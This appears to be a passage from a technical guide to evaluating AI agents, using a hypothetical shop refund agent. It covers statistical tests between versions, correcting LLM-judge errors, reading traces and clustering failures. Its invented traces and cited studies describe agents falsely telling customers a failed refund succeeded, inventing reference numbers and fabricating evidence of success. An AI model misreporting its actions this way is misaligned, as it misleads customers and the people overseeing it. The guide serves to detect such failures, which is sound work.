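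If the team only wants to know how the agent performs on these particular 100 tasks, the choice of tasks no longer adds uncertainty, and repeated runs are what the team needs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* takes this approach with the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% probability takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. With only 100 similar tasks, the standard deviation would rise to about 3.4 points.

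The runs still vary when the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses its words, is set to zero. In the same experiments, standard deviations at that setting exceeded 1.5 points in several configurations, partly because of rounding differences in the computers that run the models. Setting the temperature to zero can also change how many tasks the agent solves. One agent solved 31.4% at its normal temperature and 20.4% at zero. The shop should test its agent at the temperature its customers will get.

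### Comparing two versions

Suppose the old version passed 72 of the 100 tasks and the reworded one passes 80. The two intervals overlap widely, but because both versions attempted the same tasks, it is better to compare their results task by task. Both versions passed 68 tasks and both failed 16. Of the other 16, the reworded version passed 12 that the old one had failed and failed 4 that the old one had passed.

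The exact McNemar test uses only these 16. If the new wording made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, would be about 0.08. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the evidence for an improvement is suggestive but weak. An approximate version of the test gives 0.046 for the same figures, which is a good reason to choose the test before seeing the results.

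The exact test can't reach p < 0.05 with fewer than six changed results, even if all of them change in the same direction. Five give p = 0.063 and six give 0.031. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that, on a set of 60 tasks, an agent that truly improved on 5% of them would show a significant result only about 8% of the time, and that a reliable test would need 157 tasks. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that no task newly fails by chance.

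Liu and Han measured how often such chance changes occur. They ran seven models in three agent harnesses, then repeated many of the runs without changes. On 45 hard programming tasks, a typical rerun changed the result of 13% of the tasks, the same share as switching to a different harness. At that rate, they would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time with 45 tasks. With 445 tasks, they could detect a difference of about 5 points with 80% probability.

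They also show that a single comparison can mislead. In a first run with one model on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, one scored 3.4 points below another, a statistically significant difference. When both runs were combined, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant. Liu and Han therefore recommend rerunning the unchanged agent as a control. If rerunning the shop's old version changes 14 results, 16 changes after a new instruction are weak evidence that the instruction had an effect. A developer who runs several trials of each version per task should average them for each task before comparing the versions.

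A developer who tests twenty useless instructions at the 0.05 threshold can expect about one of them to look effective, so the threshold must get stricter as comparisons are added. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, calculates intervals and paired tests from a table of results and makes this correction. When it was applied to a public ranking of models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant.

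Statistical significance doesn't settle whether a change is worth making. *AgentAssay* (2026) reports a regression only if the drop is both statistically significant and larger than a minimum the team has set in advance. The minimum prevents alarms over tiny differences in very large sets. In small sets, the greater danger is missing a serious fault, because it may affect only a few tasks. The shop's developer should read the four newly failed traces whatever the p-value. One new case of the agent giving a refund without checking the customer's identity is enough to stop the release.

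### Correcting for the errors of an LLM judge

The calculations so far assume that the graders are right. When an LLM judge decides whether the agent described the refund policy correctly, its mistakes also affect the rate, and running more trials won't correct them. Two figures describe these mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable runs that it doesn't flag. Overall agreement with experts is less useful because, if 14% of runs contain a violation, a judge that never flags anything agrees with the experts 86% of the time.

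Suppose the judge flags 20% of 1,000 runs, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) ≈ 0.14

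Working forwards confirms the result. The judge flags 114 of the roughly 143 runs with a violation, and wrongly flags 86 of the 857 acceptable runs. So 86 of its 200 flags (43%) are false alarms, even though it classifies most runs correctly.

To find the judge's sensitivity and specificity, experts have to label a sample of runs without seeing its verdicts. The runs must be fresh, because the judge will look too good on examples the team used to improve its prompt. Lee and colleagues also provide a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both figures. With 100 labelled violations and 100 labelled acceptable runs, the shop's interval would still extend from about 5% to 22%. Labelling 50 violations and 150 acceptable runs instead would narrow it slightly, since most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling ten of each kind first,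 then deciding how to divide the rest.

This correction is hard to justify for a single measurement. If experts ignored the judge and labelled 200 randomly chosen runs, they would get a more precise estimate, 14% plus or minus about 5 points. Finding 100 violations at that rate would also mean reading about 700 random runs. Taking them from the runs the judge flagged would be quicker, but would leave out every violation it missed and make its sensitivity look perfect. The correction becomes worthwhile with a better judge, or if the shop can reuse the labels for many later batches.

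Reusing the labels requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same on the new runs, though the share of violations can change. A change to the agent can easily break this assumption. Suppose a new version violates the policy as often as before but sounds more confident, and the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The judge will now flag only 17% of runs, and a correction that uses the old sensitivity and specificity will report a drop in violations from 14% to 10%.

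*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case with real models. On biology questions, one model was 4.8 points more accurate than another, but a correction that used the same judge error rates for both models put the more accurate one 33 points behind, with an interval that clearly excluded zero. The judge was nearly useless on the more accurate model's answers, where sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for the other model. The correction formula divides by this quantity, so a small value greatly magnifies any error.

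Fiedler recommends labelling each model's answers separately and reporting the judge's error rates with their intervals. With separate labels, a method called PPI++ worked better; it starts from the experts' labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. In the biology comparison it identified the right model but still exaggerated its lead, putting it at 13 to 15 points. When the judge is this poor, improving it is better than correcting its scores. Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each criterion and allowing the answer "Unknown" when the trace has too little information. The shop would have to pass those cases to a person, because the formula handles only yes and no.

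### How CORE-Bench went from 42% to 95%

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code and data. Opus 4.5's score rose both after a change of agent harness and after repairs to the tasks and graders. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* separates the two effects.

The model scored 42% in the makers' own agent harness. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran it in Claude Code instead, and the score rose to 78%. Carlini also noticed grading errors. The makers then checked the answers by hand, accepted the model's results on eight tasks that the grader had marked wrong, and removed one task because a dataset it needed was no longer online. This brought the score to 95%.

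Some of the errors came from the rule for accepting answers. The makers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within the range those runs predicted. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range had no width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by a tiny rounding error. Nobody noticed while the best agents scored around 20%, because those agents rarely got far enough to be wrongly rejected.

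Changing the harness therefore added 36 points and the repairs added 17, but this split depends on the order in which the changes were made. If the repairs had come first, they might have added less, because the model would probably have produced fewer correct answers in the old harness for the grader to reject. The older model Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower in Claude Code than in the makers' own harness, so Claude Code is not better for every model.

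Repairs to Terminal-Bench had similar effects on a larger scale. Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks and compared 19 agents before and after fixing them. Individual scores moved by up to 12 points, although the ranking stayed much the same. Some repairs made tasks stricter, and the two weakest agents lost points. A team that inspects only failed trials can only correct the score upward and will miss trials that passed wrongly, so it should read some of the passes too.

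After such repairs, the old and new scores no longer measure the same thing. If the shop corrected only a grader, it can apply the corrected grader to the traces and databases saved from the agent's previous version. If it changed a customer's message, the database or a time limit, it has to run that version again.

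## How are failures found by reading traces?

After a batch run, the shop's developers know which trials failed, but a failed database comparison doesn't show what the agent did wrong. To find out, somebody has to read the traces and sort the mistakes, which is called error analysis. It works equally well on conversations with real customers, which have no grader.

The method comes from grounded theory, an approach to social research that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in 1967. Researchers read interviews or field notes and develop categories from the material instead of starting with a prepared list. They call labelling the material "coding", which is unrelated to programming. Husain and Shankar (2025) adapt three ideas from grounded theory to language models in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*. In open coding, a reader writes free notes on each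 trace. In axial coding, the reader groups similar notes into categories. The reader stops at saturation, when new traces no longer reveal new failure modes or change the existing ones.

### From eight notes to three categories

Suppose an employee who knows the refund rules reads eight failed traces and writes one note on each. The last column shows how the employee groups the notes afterwards.

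| Trace | Note (open coding) | Category (axial coding) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer has two orders with a kettle. Agent opened the older one without asking, then refused the refund as too late | Guessed the order or item |
| 2 | Counted the 30 days from the order date, not from delivery. Refused a refund on day 27 | Wrong start date |
| 3 | `issue_refund` timed out. Agent wrote that the money was on its way | Announced a failed refund |
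| 4 | Customer wrote "the pan". The order has two pans. Agent refunded the dearer one | Guessed the order or item |
| 5 | Two orders each contain a lamp. Agent picked one, and the customer meant the other | Guessed the order or item |
| 6 | Counted from the day the parcel left the warehouse. Refused a refund on day 29 | Wrong start date |
| 7 | `issue_refund` returned "card expired". Agent gave the customer an invented reference number | Announced a failed refund |
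| 8 | Customer asked to return "the gift". Agent assumed this was the vase | Guessed the order or item |

The agent guessed in four traces, used the wrong start date in two and announced a failed refund in two. Traces 1, 2 and 6 all ended with a wrongly refused refund, so sorting traces by ending would have grouped them. But in trace 1 the agent applied the deadline correctly to the wrong order, so a clearer instruction about counting days would not have helped.

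A category should be specific enough for a second person to tell whether a trace belongs in it. "Refund mistakes" is too broad, because it would cover all eight traces and wouldn't help anyone find a fix. A checkable category would be "The customer's words matched more than one order or item, and the agent chose one without asking." The number of traces in each category can help decide where to start, but it doesn't measure harm. The two customers waiting for money that will never arrive may matter more to the shop than the four whose orders the agent guessed.

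Writing notes before choosing categories also seems to make readers more consistent. In Atla's *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* (2025), experts marked errors in about 50 failed τ-bench traces. Their agreement on where the errors were was 0.865, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on the type of error was only 0.094 when they had to choose from a fixed list, but 0.759 when they wrote free comments that were sorted into categories afterwards. Atla sells software for this kind of analysis, and it didn't report how much practice the experts had with the fixed list. Other teams have reached high agreement with fixed categories after several rounds of discussing the definitions.

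Husain and Shankar want a domain expert to write the notes, ideally a single person whose judgement is final. Using one person is quick and avoids long arguments about borderline cases, but it doesn't show whether a colleague would have seen the same errors.

### Why readers note the first error

An early error often causes later ones, so Husain and Shankar advise beginners to note the first failure in each trace. In trace 1, the note should start with the wrong order, even though the mistaken refusal is easier to spot.

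Failures in long runs can stay hidden for many steps. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs of programming agents. In half of the runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16. In one run, the agent tried to enter a project folder at step 2, saw no error message and assumed it had succeeded. It then built a whole website in the wrong folder, and nothing looked wrong until a command failed at step 23. A reader who blamed that command would have tried to fix it instead of the mistake at step 2.

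The reader should leave the cause of the error for later. Trace 2 shows that the agent counted from the order date, but the cause could be an unclear instruction, a field that `get_order` labels only "date", or a mistake by the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that one trace can support several explanations. The developers can test them by changing one thing at a time and rerunning the task, which is worth the effort for a common failure but not for every note.

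For agents with a fixed sequence of stages, hamel.dev's *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?*, another page of Husain and Shankar's FAQ, suggests making a table of where runs fail. Each row is the last stage that succeeded, and each column is the first stage that failed. In its example of an agent that queries databases, 12 runs failed between writing a query and executing it, while 2 failed between choosing a tool and planning a calendar entry. The developers would then examine the query step more closely.

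Agents correct many of their own mistakes, so the first error in a run is not always the one that made it fail. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) counted 381 errors in 50 failed runs. One error in each run led to the failure, and the agents later repaired 62% of the others. Zhao and colleagues found at least one error in 71% of successful runs. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked for the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover.

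For a shop agent, the two rules will usually pick the same step. Barke and colleagues found only 52 errors in 39 failed retail runs on τ-bench, or 1.3 per run. They found 295 errors in 44 failed runs of a general agent that browses the web and handles files, or nearly seven per run. In runs like these, a reader who always stopped at the first error would often record a harmless one.

### Are 30 traces enough?

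In guidance revised in September 2026, Husain and Shankar recommend reading at least 30 traces before looking at a model's suggestions. The model then searches the remaining traces for likely cases of the failures the reader has described, and the reader accepts or rejects each one. They consider a pool of roughly 100 varied traces a useful guide for this stage, but the reader no longer has to go through all of them in order. They report no experiment behind these numbers.

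Some arithmetic shows what such numbers can achieve. If a fault affects a share f of all traces, the probability that it appears at least once in n randomly chosen traces is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of traces with the fault | Appears in 30 traces | Appears in 100 traces |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99% |
| 5% | 79% | 99% |
| 2% | 45% | 87% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% |

Reading 30 traces is enough to find the common faults, but will more often than not miss a fault that occurs in 2% of traces. At 1,000 conversations a week, that fault affects about 20 customers a week. Even if the fault appears once, the reader may dismiss it as an accident. The chance of seeing it at least twice is only 12% in 30 traces and 60% in 100.

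Even when a reader reaches saturation and finds nothing new in 30 more random traces, some faults may remain unseen. By the same calculation, a fault that affects one trace in 20 has a 21% chance of appearing in none of those 30.

The 87% figure also assumes that somebody would notice the fault wherever it appears in the 100 traces. If the fault is missing from the first 30, the reader hasn't described it, so the model isn't searching for it in the other 70. The reader can reduce the risk of missing it by also opening some traces that the model did not suggest. The calculation also assumes a random pool, whereas Husain and Shankar suggest letting a model group the data and choose a varied sample. This helps if traces with the fault look different from the others, but may not otherwise.

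Annotators in Barke et al. spent an average of 20 minutes on each τ-bench run. At that speed, reading 30 traces would take ten hours, and reading 100 would take more than 33. Noting only the first error in each trace should be faster, since these annotators recorded every error and the reason for it.

### Which traces to read

If the shop has 5,000 conversations from the past month, someone has to choose which ones to read. Each common way of choosing them misses some kinds of failure.

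| Method | Strength | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Estimates how common each failure is | Rare failures |
| Clustered: a few traces from each group of similar ones | Covers unusual kinds of request | Failures that look like ordinary successful conversations |
| Outliers: very long traces, repeated errors, odd sequences of tool calls | Finds loops and breakdowns quickly | Short, smooth conversations with a wrong result |
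| Flagged by a classifier | Yields many failures per hour of reading | Failures the classifier does not recognise |
| User feedback | Finds what annoys customers | Errors that customers don't notice or that benefit them |

The shop's wrong start date illustrates the second and third rows. A faulty refusal on day 27 has the same topic, length and tool calls as a correct refusal on day 37. Clustering by topic would group them together, and the faulty one would not look like an outlier.

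A classifier catches more failures when it knows what the task requires. Zhao and colleagues showed a model the beginnings of programming runs and asked whether each had already gone wrong beyond recovery. The model was right in 82% of the cases it flagged, but it caught at most 28.8% of the runs it should have flagged. Where the agent had ignored a stated requirement, the model caught 3% of cases when given only the task's name and 22% when also given the main requirements. Finished traces contain more evidence than these partial ones, but the shop should still give its classifier the refund policy.

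Feedback has a similar weakness when agents falsely claim success. In the same study, 26% of failed runs contained fabricated evidence of success. A customer who believes a refund is on its way won't complain that day, and may never connect the missing money with the conversation.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends combining several methods: regular samples for experts to read, user reports linked to the matching traces, and automatic alerts for unusual tool calls or repeated failed steps. If the shop does this, it should count failures in the random sample separately, because four guessed orders among eight complaints can't be used to estimate how often the agent guesses in ordinary conversations.

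### When the criteria change during reading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" for the way people's standards change as they read outputs. They had built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, writes graders for them and asks the user to mark outputs as good or bad. Nine people who work with language models in industry tried it on a program that extracted names and other entities from tweets.

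Shankar and colleagues saw some participants add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpret criteria they already had. Two participants had required all extracted entities to be proper nouns, but wanted to require only that most be proper nouns after seeing that many outputs contained a few that weren't. Another, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it," couldn't decide whether a brand name taken from a hashtag should count until they saw outputs with and without the hash sign.

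Several participants went back to change earlier marks. One of them sometimes marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with previous marks, without believing it was bad. Another thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 outputs before choosing any criteria, which is not far from the 30 traces that Husain and Shankar now recommend. (Shreya Shankar is an author of both texts.)

The study was small, and its participants graded short outputs in a single session. But Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria permanently, because participants adapted them to the outputs they saw, and a new model or prompt produces new outputs. For the shop, this means it needs to revisit its categories after each major change to the agent and recheck earlier traces whenever a definition changes. Barke and colleagues finalized their definitions once new traces stopped adding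 anything, then relabelled the traces they had already read.

Revising criteria to fit the outputs carries some risk. Changing "all" to "most" may correct a standard that was too strict, or it may lower the standard to whatever the model can manage. The shop can let its trace readers redefine what counts as an unclear explanation, but not the €100 limit.

### Two large studies of traces

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used the same method on a much larger scale in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which studies systems where several agents work together, for example as a simulated software company. Six experts read 150 traces, averaging over 15,000 lines each, from five such systems until they stopped finding new kinds of failure. This took each expert more than 20 hours. The result was MAST, a list of 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the system's design, misunderstandings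 between agents, and poor checking of results.

Three annotators labelled five traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the list to make the definitions usable by others. They repeated this twice with new traces. In the final rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On two systems not used to create the list, kappa was 0.79.

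These figures rest on small numbers of traces, 15 for the 0.88. MAST's best-known figures are the frequencies of each failure mode across 1,642 traces. Repeating steps was the most common system-design fault, at 15.7%. OpenAI's o1 model labeled the traces for these frequencies. Its labels matched the experts' 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77, but it found only 77% of the failure modes the experts had marked. Agreement could reach 94% despite these misses because most failure modes are absent from most traces.

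Such a list can help developers fix a system. In the simulated software company, for example, the agent playing the product chief sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Cemri and colleagues changed the workflow to give the chief executive the last word, and report a 9.4% increase in successful tasks.

Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 traces of single agents working with files, spreadsheets and databases. The traces came from three models on ten kinds of task in a benchmark from Roig's company, Kamiwaza AI. For each combination, Roig drew 30 at random from about 240. Four patterns recurred across models:

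- Agents acted before checking, for example by guessing the columns of a database table instead of looking them up.
- When something they needed was missing, they substituted something plausible.
- Irrelevant data led them astray.
- Under heavy demands, they produced malformed tool calls or got stuck in loops.

Roig noted patterns as they appeared, then checked whether those found in later models also occurred in earlier ones. Roig was the only reader, so could not measure agreement between readers. The three models ran without extended reasoning, so the patterns may be less common in current agents. The second pattern would cost the shop money if an agent that couldn't find order 4417 refunded a similar order.

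Adopting one of these lists does not replace reading the traces, because some failure modes depend on the kind of system. MAST does include a failure to ask for clarification, which covers the shop's four guessed orders. But *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found that three MAST modes, including repeated steps, do not arise when each agent keeps its own private context, and that new modes appear. Barke and colleagues needed labels that MAST lacks, such as a blocked action or a request for which the agent has no tool. Blocked actions caused 20.5% of their web-browsing agent's failures but none of the failures in the retail tasks. The largest category in the retail tasks, at a third of failures, was incomplete information about what the customer wanted.

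Finding a failure mode in a trace doesn't prove that it caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to successful runs as well as failed ones. For one model, faulty checking of results appeared in 94% of failed runs, but also in 50% of successful ones. After its reader has written the first notes, the shop could use a published list to look for anything the reader overlooked.

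### Can a model diagnose a single run?

Reading traces is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. To test a model at this, they give it one failed trace and ask where the agent went wrong, which is harder than deciding whether the agent failed.

In the first results, from 2025, language models were poor at finding errors in traces. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), experts marked 841 errors in 148 traces of agents that searched the web or repaired software. The models had to give both the location and the type of each error. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, achieved a joint accuracy of 11%. Some traces were too long for the models to read in full.

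*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a narrower task, in which they name one agent and one step for each failure. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The correct answer is the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three annotators judged this from the logs. They took about 84 hours in total, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers.

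Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a model to find the error in a log: giving it the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time until it found an error, and having it repeatedly choose the half of the log it judged to contain the error. The highest accuracies were 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible and 14.2% for identifying the step where the error occurred.

Newer models do better, especially on short traces. Qi and colleagues gave models the complete log and counted an answer as correct only if it gave the exact step. Their system, TrajDebug, collects possible errors with quotations as evidence, removes those the agent later repaired, and then picks one of the rest.

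| Failed runs | Average steps | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | TrajDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically generated systems | 9 | 28.6% | 46.8% | 46.8% | 48.4% |
| Who&When, hand-built system | 52 | 13.8% | 27.6% | 20.7% | 22.4% |
| τ²-bench, customer service | 29 | 41.5% | 45.3% | 52.5% | 52.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro, programming | 120 | 10.5% | 17.4% | 17.4% | 24.4% |

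On customer-service runs, the best systems therefore find the right step about half the time. Newer, stronger models may do better, but general ability predicts this skill poorly. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average of the seven models that Qi and colleagues tested. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, found that GPT-5.1 did not consistently beat the older GPT-4o.

Part of the problem is that people disagree about which step a model should name. According to Bi and colleagues, the annotators of Who&When generally marked the first mistake, while their own system looks for the error that best explains the failure. Many of the GPT-5.1 answers marked wrong were later steps in the same chain of errors. Allowing an answer to be three steps off raised GPT-5.1's score on the automatically generated systems from 21% to 79%, but those runs have only about nine steps, so a three-step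 margin on each side covers most of the run. On the longer runs of the hand-built system, the same margin raised the score from 3% to 29%.

AgentRx, built by Barke and colleagues, gives the model more evidence. It turns the tools' specifications, the policy and earlier tool results into rules, checks every step against them, and passes any violations to an LLM judge. If the shop agent told a customer that 11 T-shirts were available, a rule would check the number by counting the available shirts in the tool's reply. With GPT-5 as the judge, this raised the share of correctly identified steps in τ-bench retail runs from 29.9% to 42.7%. A cheaper version that writes all its rules at once was as accurate and cost $0.18 per trace, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

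The violations can also mislead the judge. In one run, an agent wrongly believed it had downloaded a document and continued, but AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety block that occurred much later. AgentRx also never correctly labelled failures due to incomplete information from the customer, the most common kind in the retail runs. An agent that fails to ask for this information breaks no rule that the system can easily check.

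It is also unclear how well the gains carry over to other models. When Qi and colleagues ran AgentRx with an open model, Qwen3, it found the right step in 36.3% of failed τ²-bench runs, compared with 42.8% for the same model with a simple prompt. The shop would have to test such a system on traces its own expert has already diagnosed.

Atla tried an easier task on τ-bench, recognising whether a run had failed at all. A model that read the whole trace at once caught 55% of the failures (a recall of 0.55), and 72% when the trace came with a model's comments on each step. Atla sells a tool that works this way, and it published only the recall for this comparison. The improvement is hard to judge without the number of false alarms, because a model that calls every run a failure has a recall of 1.

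Imperfect diagnoses may still be useful. Qi and colleagues used TrajDebug to diagnose failures on a third of the τ²-bench retail tasks and added the resulting advice to the agent's instructions. The success rate on the remaining 76 tasks rose from 84.2% to 90.8%, or five more tasks. Advice from a simpler diagnosis raised the rate on retail tasks but lowered it on airline tasks. With so few tasks, some of these differences may be due to chance.

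For now, it makes sense to let a model propose a step and quote its evidence, and have a person check the trace. In Zhao and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted each diagnosis, then two people read the full run and decided on the final labels. Their agreement was high, with kappas from 0.78 to 0.94, but both had seen the same draft, which may have pushed them toward the same labels. This is a good reason for the shop's expert to read the first 30 traces without a model's suggestions.

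## How are many failures clustered and summarised?

After a large batch run or a busy month, the shop may have 400 failed traces. At 20 minutes each, reading them all would take one person more than three working weeks. A common shortcut is for a language model to describe each failure in a few sentences, a program to group similar descriptions, and a person to read a few traces from each group. These groups are called failure clusters. The failures in a cluster have similar descriptions, but nobody has yet shown that they share a cause.

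### From traces to named groups

PostHog's *How we built automatic clustering for LLM traces* describes one such pipeline in detail. PostHog sells analytics software, and its pipeline covers successful traces as well as failures. Adapted to the shop's 400 failures, the process has seven steps:

1. Shorten each trace. A program turns the raw record into readable text with numbered lines. If the text is still too long, the program keeps the opening and only every second, fifth or tenth line after that.
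2. Summarise it. A cheap model writes a title, an outline of the steps and a few main points with line numbers. The shop would also ask it what went wrong.
3. Turn the summary into a vector, which is a list of numbers.
4. Group the vectors that lie close together.
5. Name each group. A stronger model reads the titles in the group, opens some summaries if the titles are unclear, and writes a name and a description.
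6. Arrange the groups in a hierarchy, for example with "counts from the order date" under "misreads order data". PostHog leaves this step out, but other systems include it.
7. Link each group to its traces, so that a person can check whether they belong together.

The vectors in step 3 come from an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. "The agent counted from the order date" and "Deadline calculated from the day of purchase" share few words, but their vectors should be close. PostHog's vectors have 3,072 numbers. Distances between vectors this long are less informative, so PostHog first compresses each vector to 100 numbers using UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbours together. PostHog separately compresses the vectors to two numbers to draw the map that users see, so two dots that touch on the map may belong to different groups.

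If the program keeps only every fifth line, it may lose information early on, such as an error returned by `issue_refund`. PostHog reports that the method works well in practice, because agents pass much of the same text from step to step. For failures, it would be safer to keep every tool call, error and customer message, and cut only the long tool results.

The summary is also a diagnosis, and it can be wrong. On customer-service runs, the best systems that Qi and colleagues tested found the decisive step only about half the time. A misdiagnosed trace will probably end up in the wrong group, making one problem look more common than it is and another less common.

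### Why whole traces are poor inputs

Summarising each trace before turning it into a vector adds a step, but it removes text that would obscure the differences between failures. All the shop's traces contain the same instructions, refund policy and tool descriptions, and most are about refunds, so one wrong date among several thousand words hardly changes the vector of a whole trace. PostHog gives token counts, model versions and repeated instructions as examples of such noise. Transluce's *Best Practices*, a guide from a research organisation that makes the trace-analysis tool Docent, also advises clustering summaries of long transcripts instead of the transcripts themselves.

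Summaries can still end up grouped by subject. In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present a system that looks for weaknesses in language models by generating new test questions. They point out that vectors made from the questions alone tend to group failures by topic, even when the errors are quite different. ProbeLLM therefore has GPT-5.2 describe how each wrong answer differs from the correct one, and embeds this description together with the question. The shop could also leave product names out of its summaries, since they may cause all the failures involving kettles to be grouped together.

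### k-means and HDBSCAN

k-means is the simpler of two common ways to group vectors. The user chooses the number of groups, k, and the program places k centres among the vectors. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The user has to guess k in advance, and every failure has to join a group. If the agent once sent a refund to a stranger's card, k-means might put this case with 30 harmless questions about payment methods, and the group's name would probably not mention it.

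HDBSCAN instead looks for regions where the vectors are crowded together. It links vectors that are within a certain distance of each other, then gradually shortens that distance, so large groups break into smaller ones and isolated vectors drop out. It keeps the groups that hold together over a wide range of distances and have at least a minimum number of members. The user sets this minimum but not the number of groups. HDBSCAN labels the remaining vectors as noise.

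PostHog sets the minimum group size at five. If the shop's agent paid four customers twice, those four cases couldn't form their own group, however similar they were. They would end up among the outliers or go unnoticed in a larger group. PostHog suggests looking at outliers because they often include unusual cases and bugs.

In ProbeLLM's searches across five models, HDBSCAN treated 32% to 51% of each model's failures as noise, so a chart of only the named groups could leave out about half of the failures. The shop should report these outliers on a separate line and have somebody read a random sample of them.

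A language model can also do the grouping without vectors. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Docent, in which a large model proposes groups and a smaller one assigns each short text to them. The system then adjusts the groups so that they overlap little and cover everything. An advantage is that users can say in words what counts as similar, for example by asking for failures to be grouped by cause and not by product. However, Meng and colleagues acknowledge that Docent's summaries often contain false positives, and better grouping doesn't remove those.

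### Grouping by outcome or by cause

The invented failures below show how much depends on what counts as similar.

| Trace | What happened | Outcome | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Customer has two orders with a kettle. Agent opened the older one and refused the refund as too late | No refund issued | Guessed the order or item |
| B | Agent counted the 30 days from the order date and refused on day 28 | No refund issued | Used the wrong date |
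| C | `issue_refund` timed out. Agent said the money was on its way, but no refund existed | No refund issued | Did not check after a timeout |
| D | The order has two pans. Agent refunded the dearer one without asking which the customer meant | Wrong refund issued | Guessed the order or item |
| E | Agent counted from the last change to the order record and paid on day 41 | Wrong refund issued | Used the wrong date |
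| F | `issue_refund` timed out, although the refund had gone through. Agent called it again and paid twice | Wrong refund issued | Did not check after a timeout |

Grouping by outcome puts A, B and C under "no refund issued". A developer who sees only this name might tell the agent to be more generous. This wouldn't help the agent find the right kettle or notice a failed payment, and it could lead to more late refunds like the one in E.

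Grouping by cause gives three pairs, each with its own fix. For A and D, the agent should ask when the customer's words match more than one order or item. For B and E, `get_order` should return a clearly labelled delivery date. For C and F, the agent should look up the refund record after a timeout before it tells the customer anything or tries again.

The instructions for the summaries largely determine which grouping the shop gets. If the instructions are to describe what happened, many summaries will begin with the refused refund. A better approach is to request the outcome and the first uncorrected error in separate fields, then embed only the error. The outcome is still useful for estimating harm, and code can usually read it from the database.

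A cluster can also point to a fault in the environment. Meng and colleagues examined GPT-4o's runs on InterCode, a set of beginners' hacking tasks. They used Docent to group the reasons the agent got stuck and found that it often lacked software it needed. They then grouped the missing programs by type. After they installed these programs and turned on internet access, the success rate rose from 68.6% to 78%. Eleven tasks still failed in all five attempts, and a manual check found that four of them were broken. The rerun tested whether the suspected causes mattered, but it doesn't separate the effect of the software from that of the internet access.

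The second grouping in this example is a simple hierarchy. "Missing software" is too broad to fix, but a developer with a list of the missing programs can install them. Transluce's *Docent Agent* recommends dividing groups until each failure mode is specific enough that a developer knows what to do next, but still common in the data. These two aims eventually conflict. If the shop splits "guessed the order or item" by product, each group is very specific but has only one or two traces, and all the groups need the same repair.

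### Fixed categories or categories from the data

The pipeline described so far derives its categories from the traces. Amazon and Google instead start with fixed lists of categories and look for clusters within them.

AWS's *AgentCore insights* describes an Amazon tool, now in public preview, that analyses each session separately to find failures, the step where each occurred and the likely cause. The tool then groups the failures on three levels. AWS's *How it works* lists ten broad categories, including execution errors, hallucinations, incorrect actions and repetitive behaviour. These are divided into subcategories, such as rate limiting, and then into clusters of failures with the same apparent root cause. For each cluster, the tool describes the cause and gives the number of affected sessions and a list of them.

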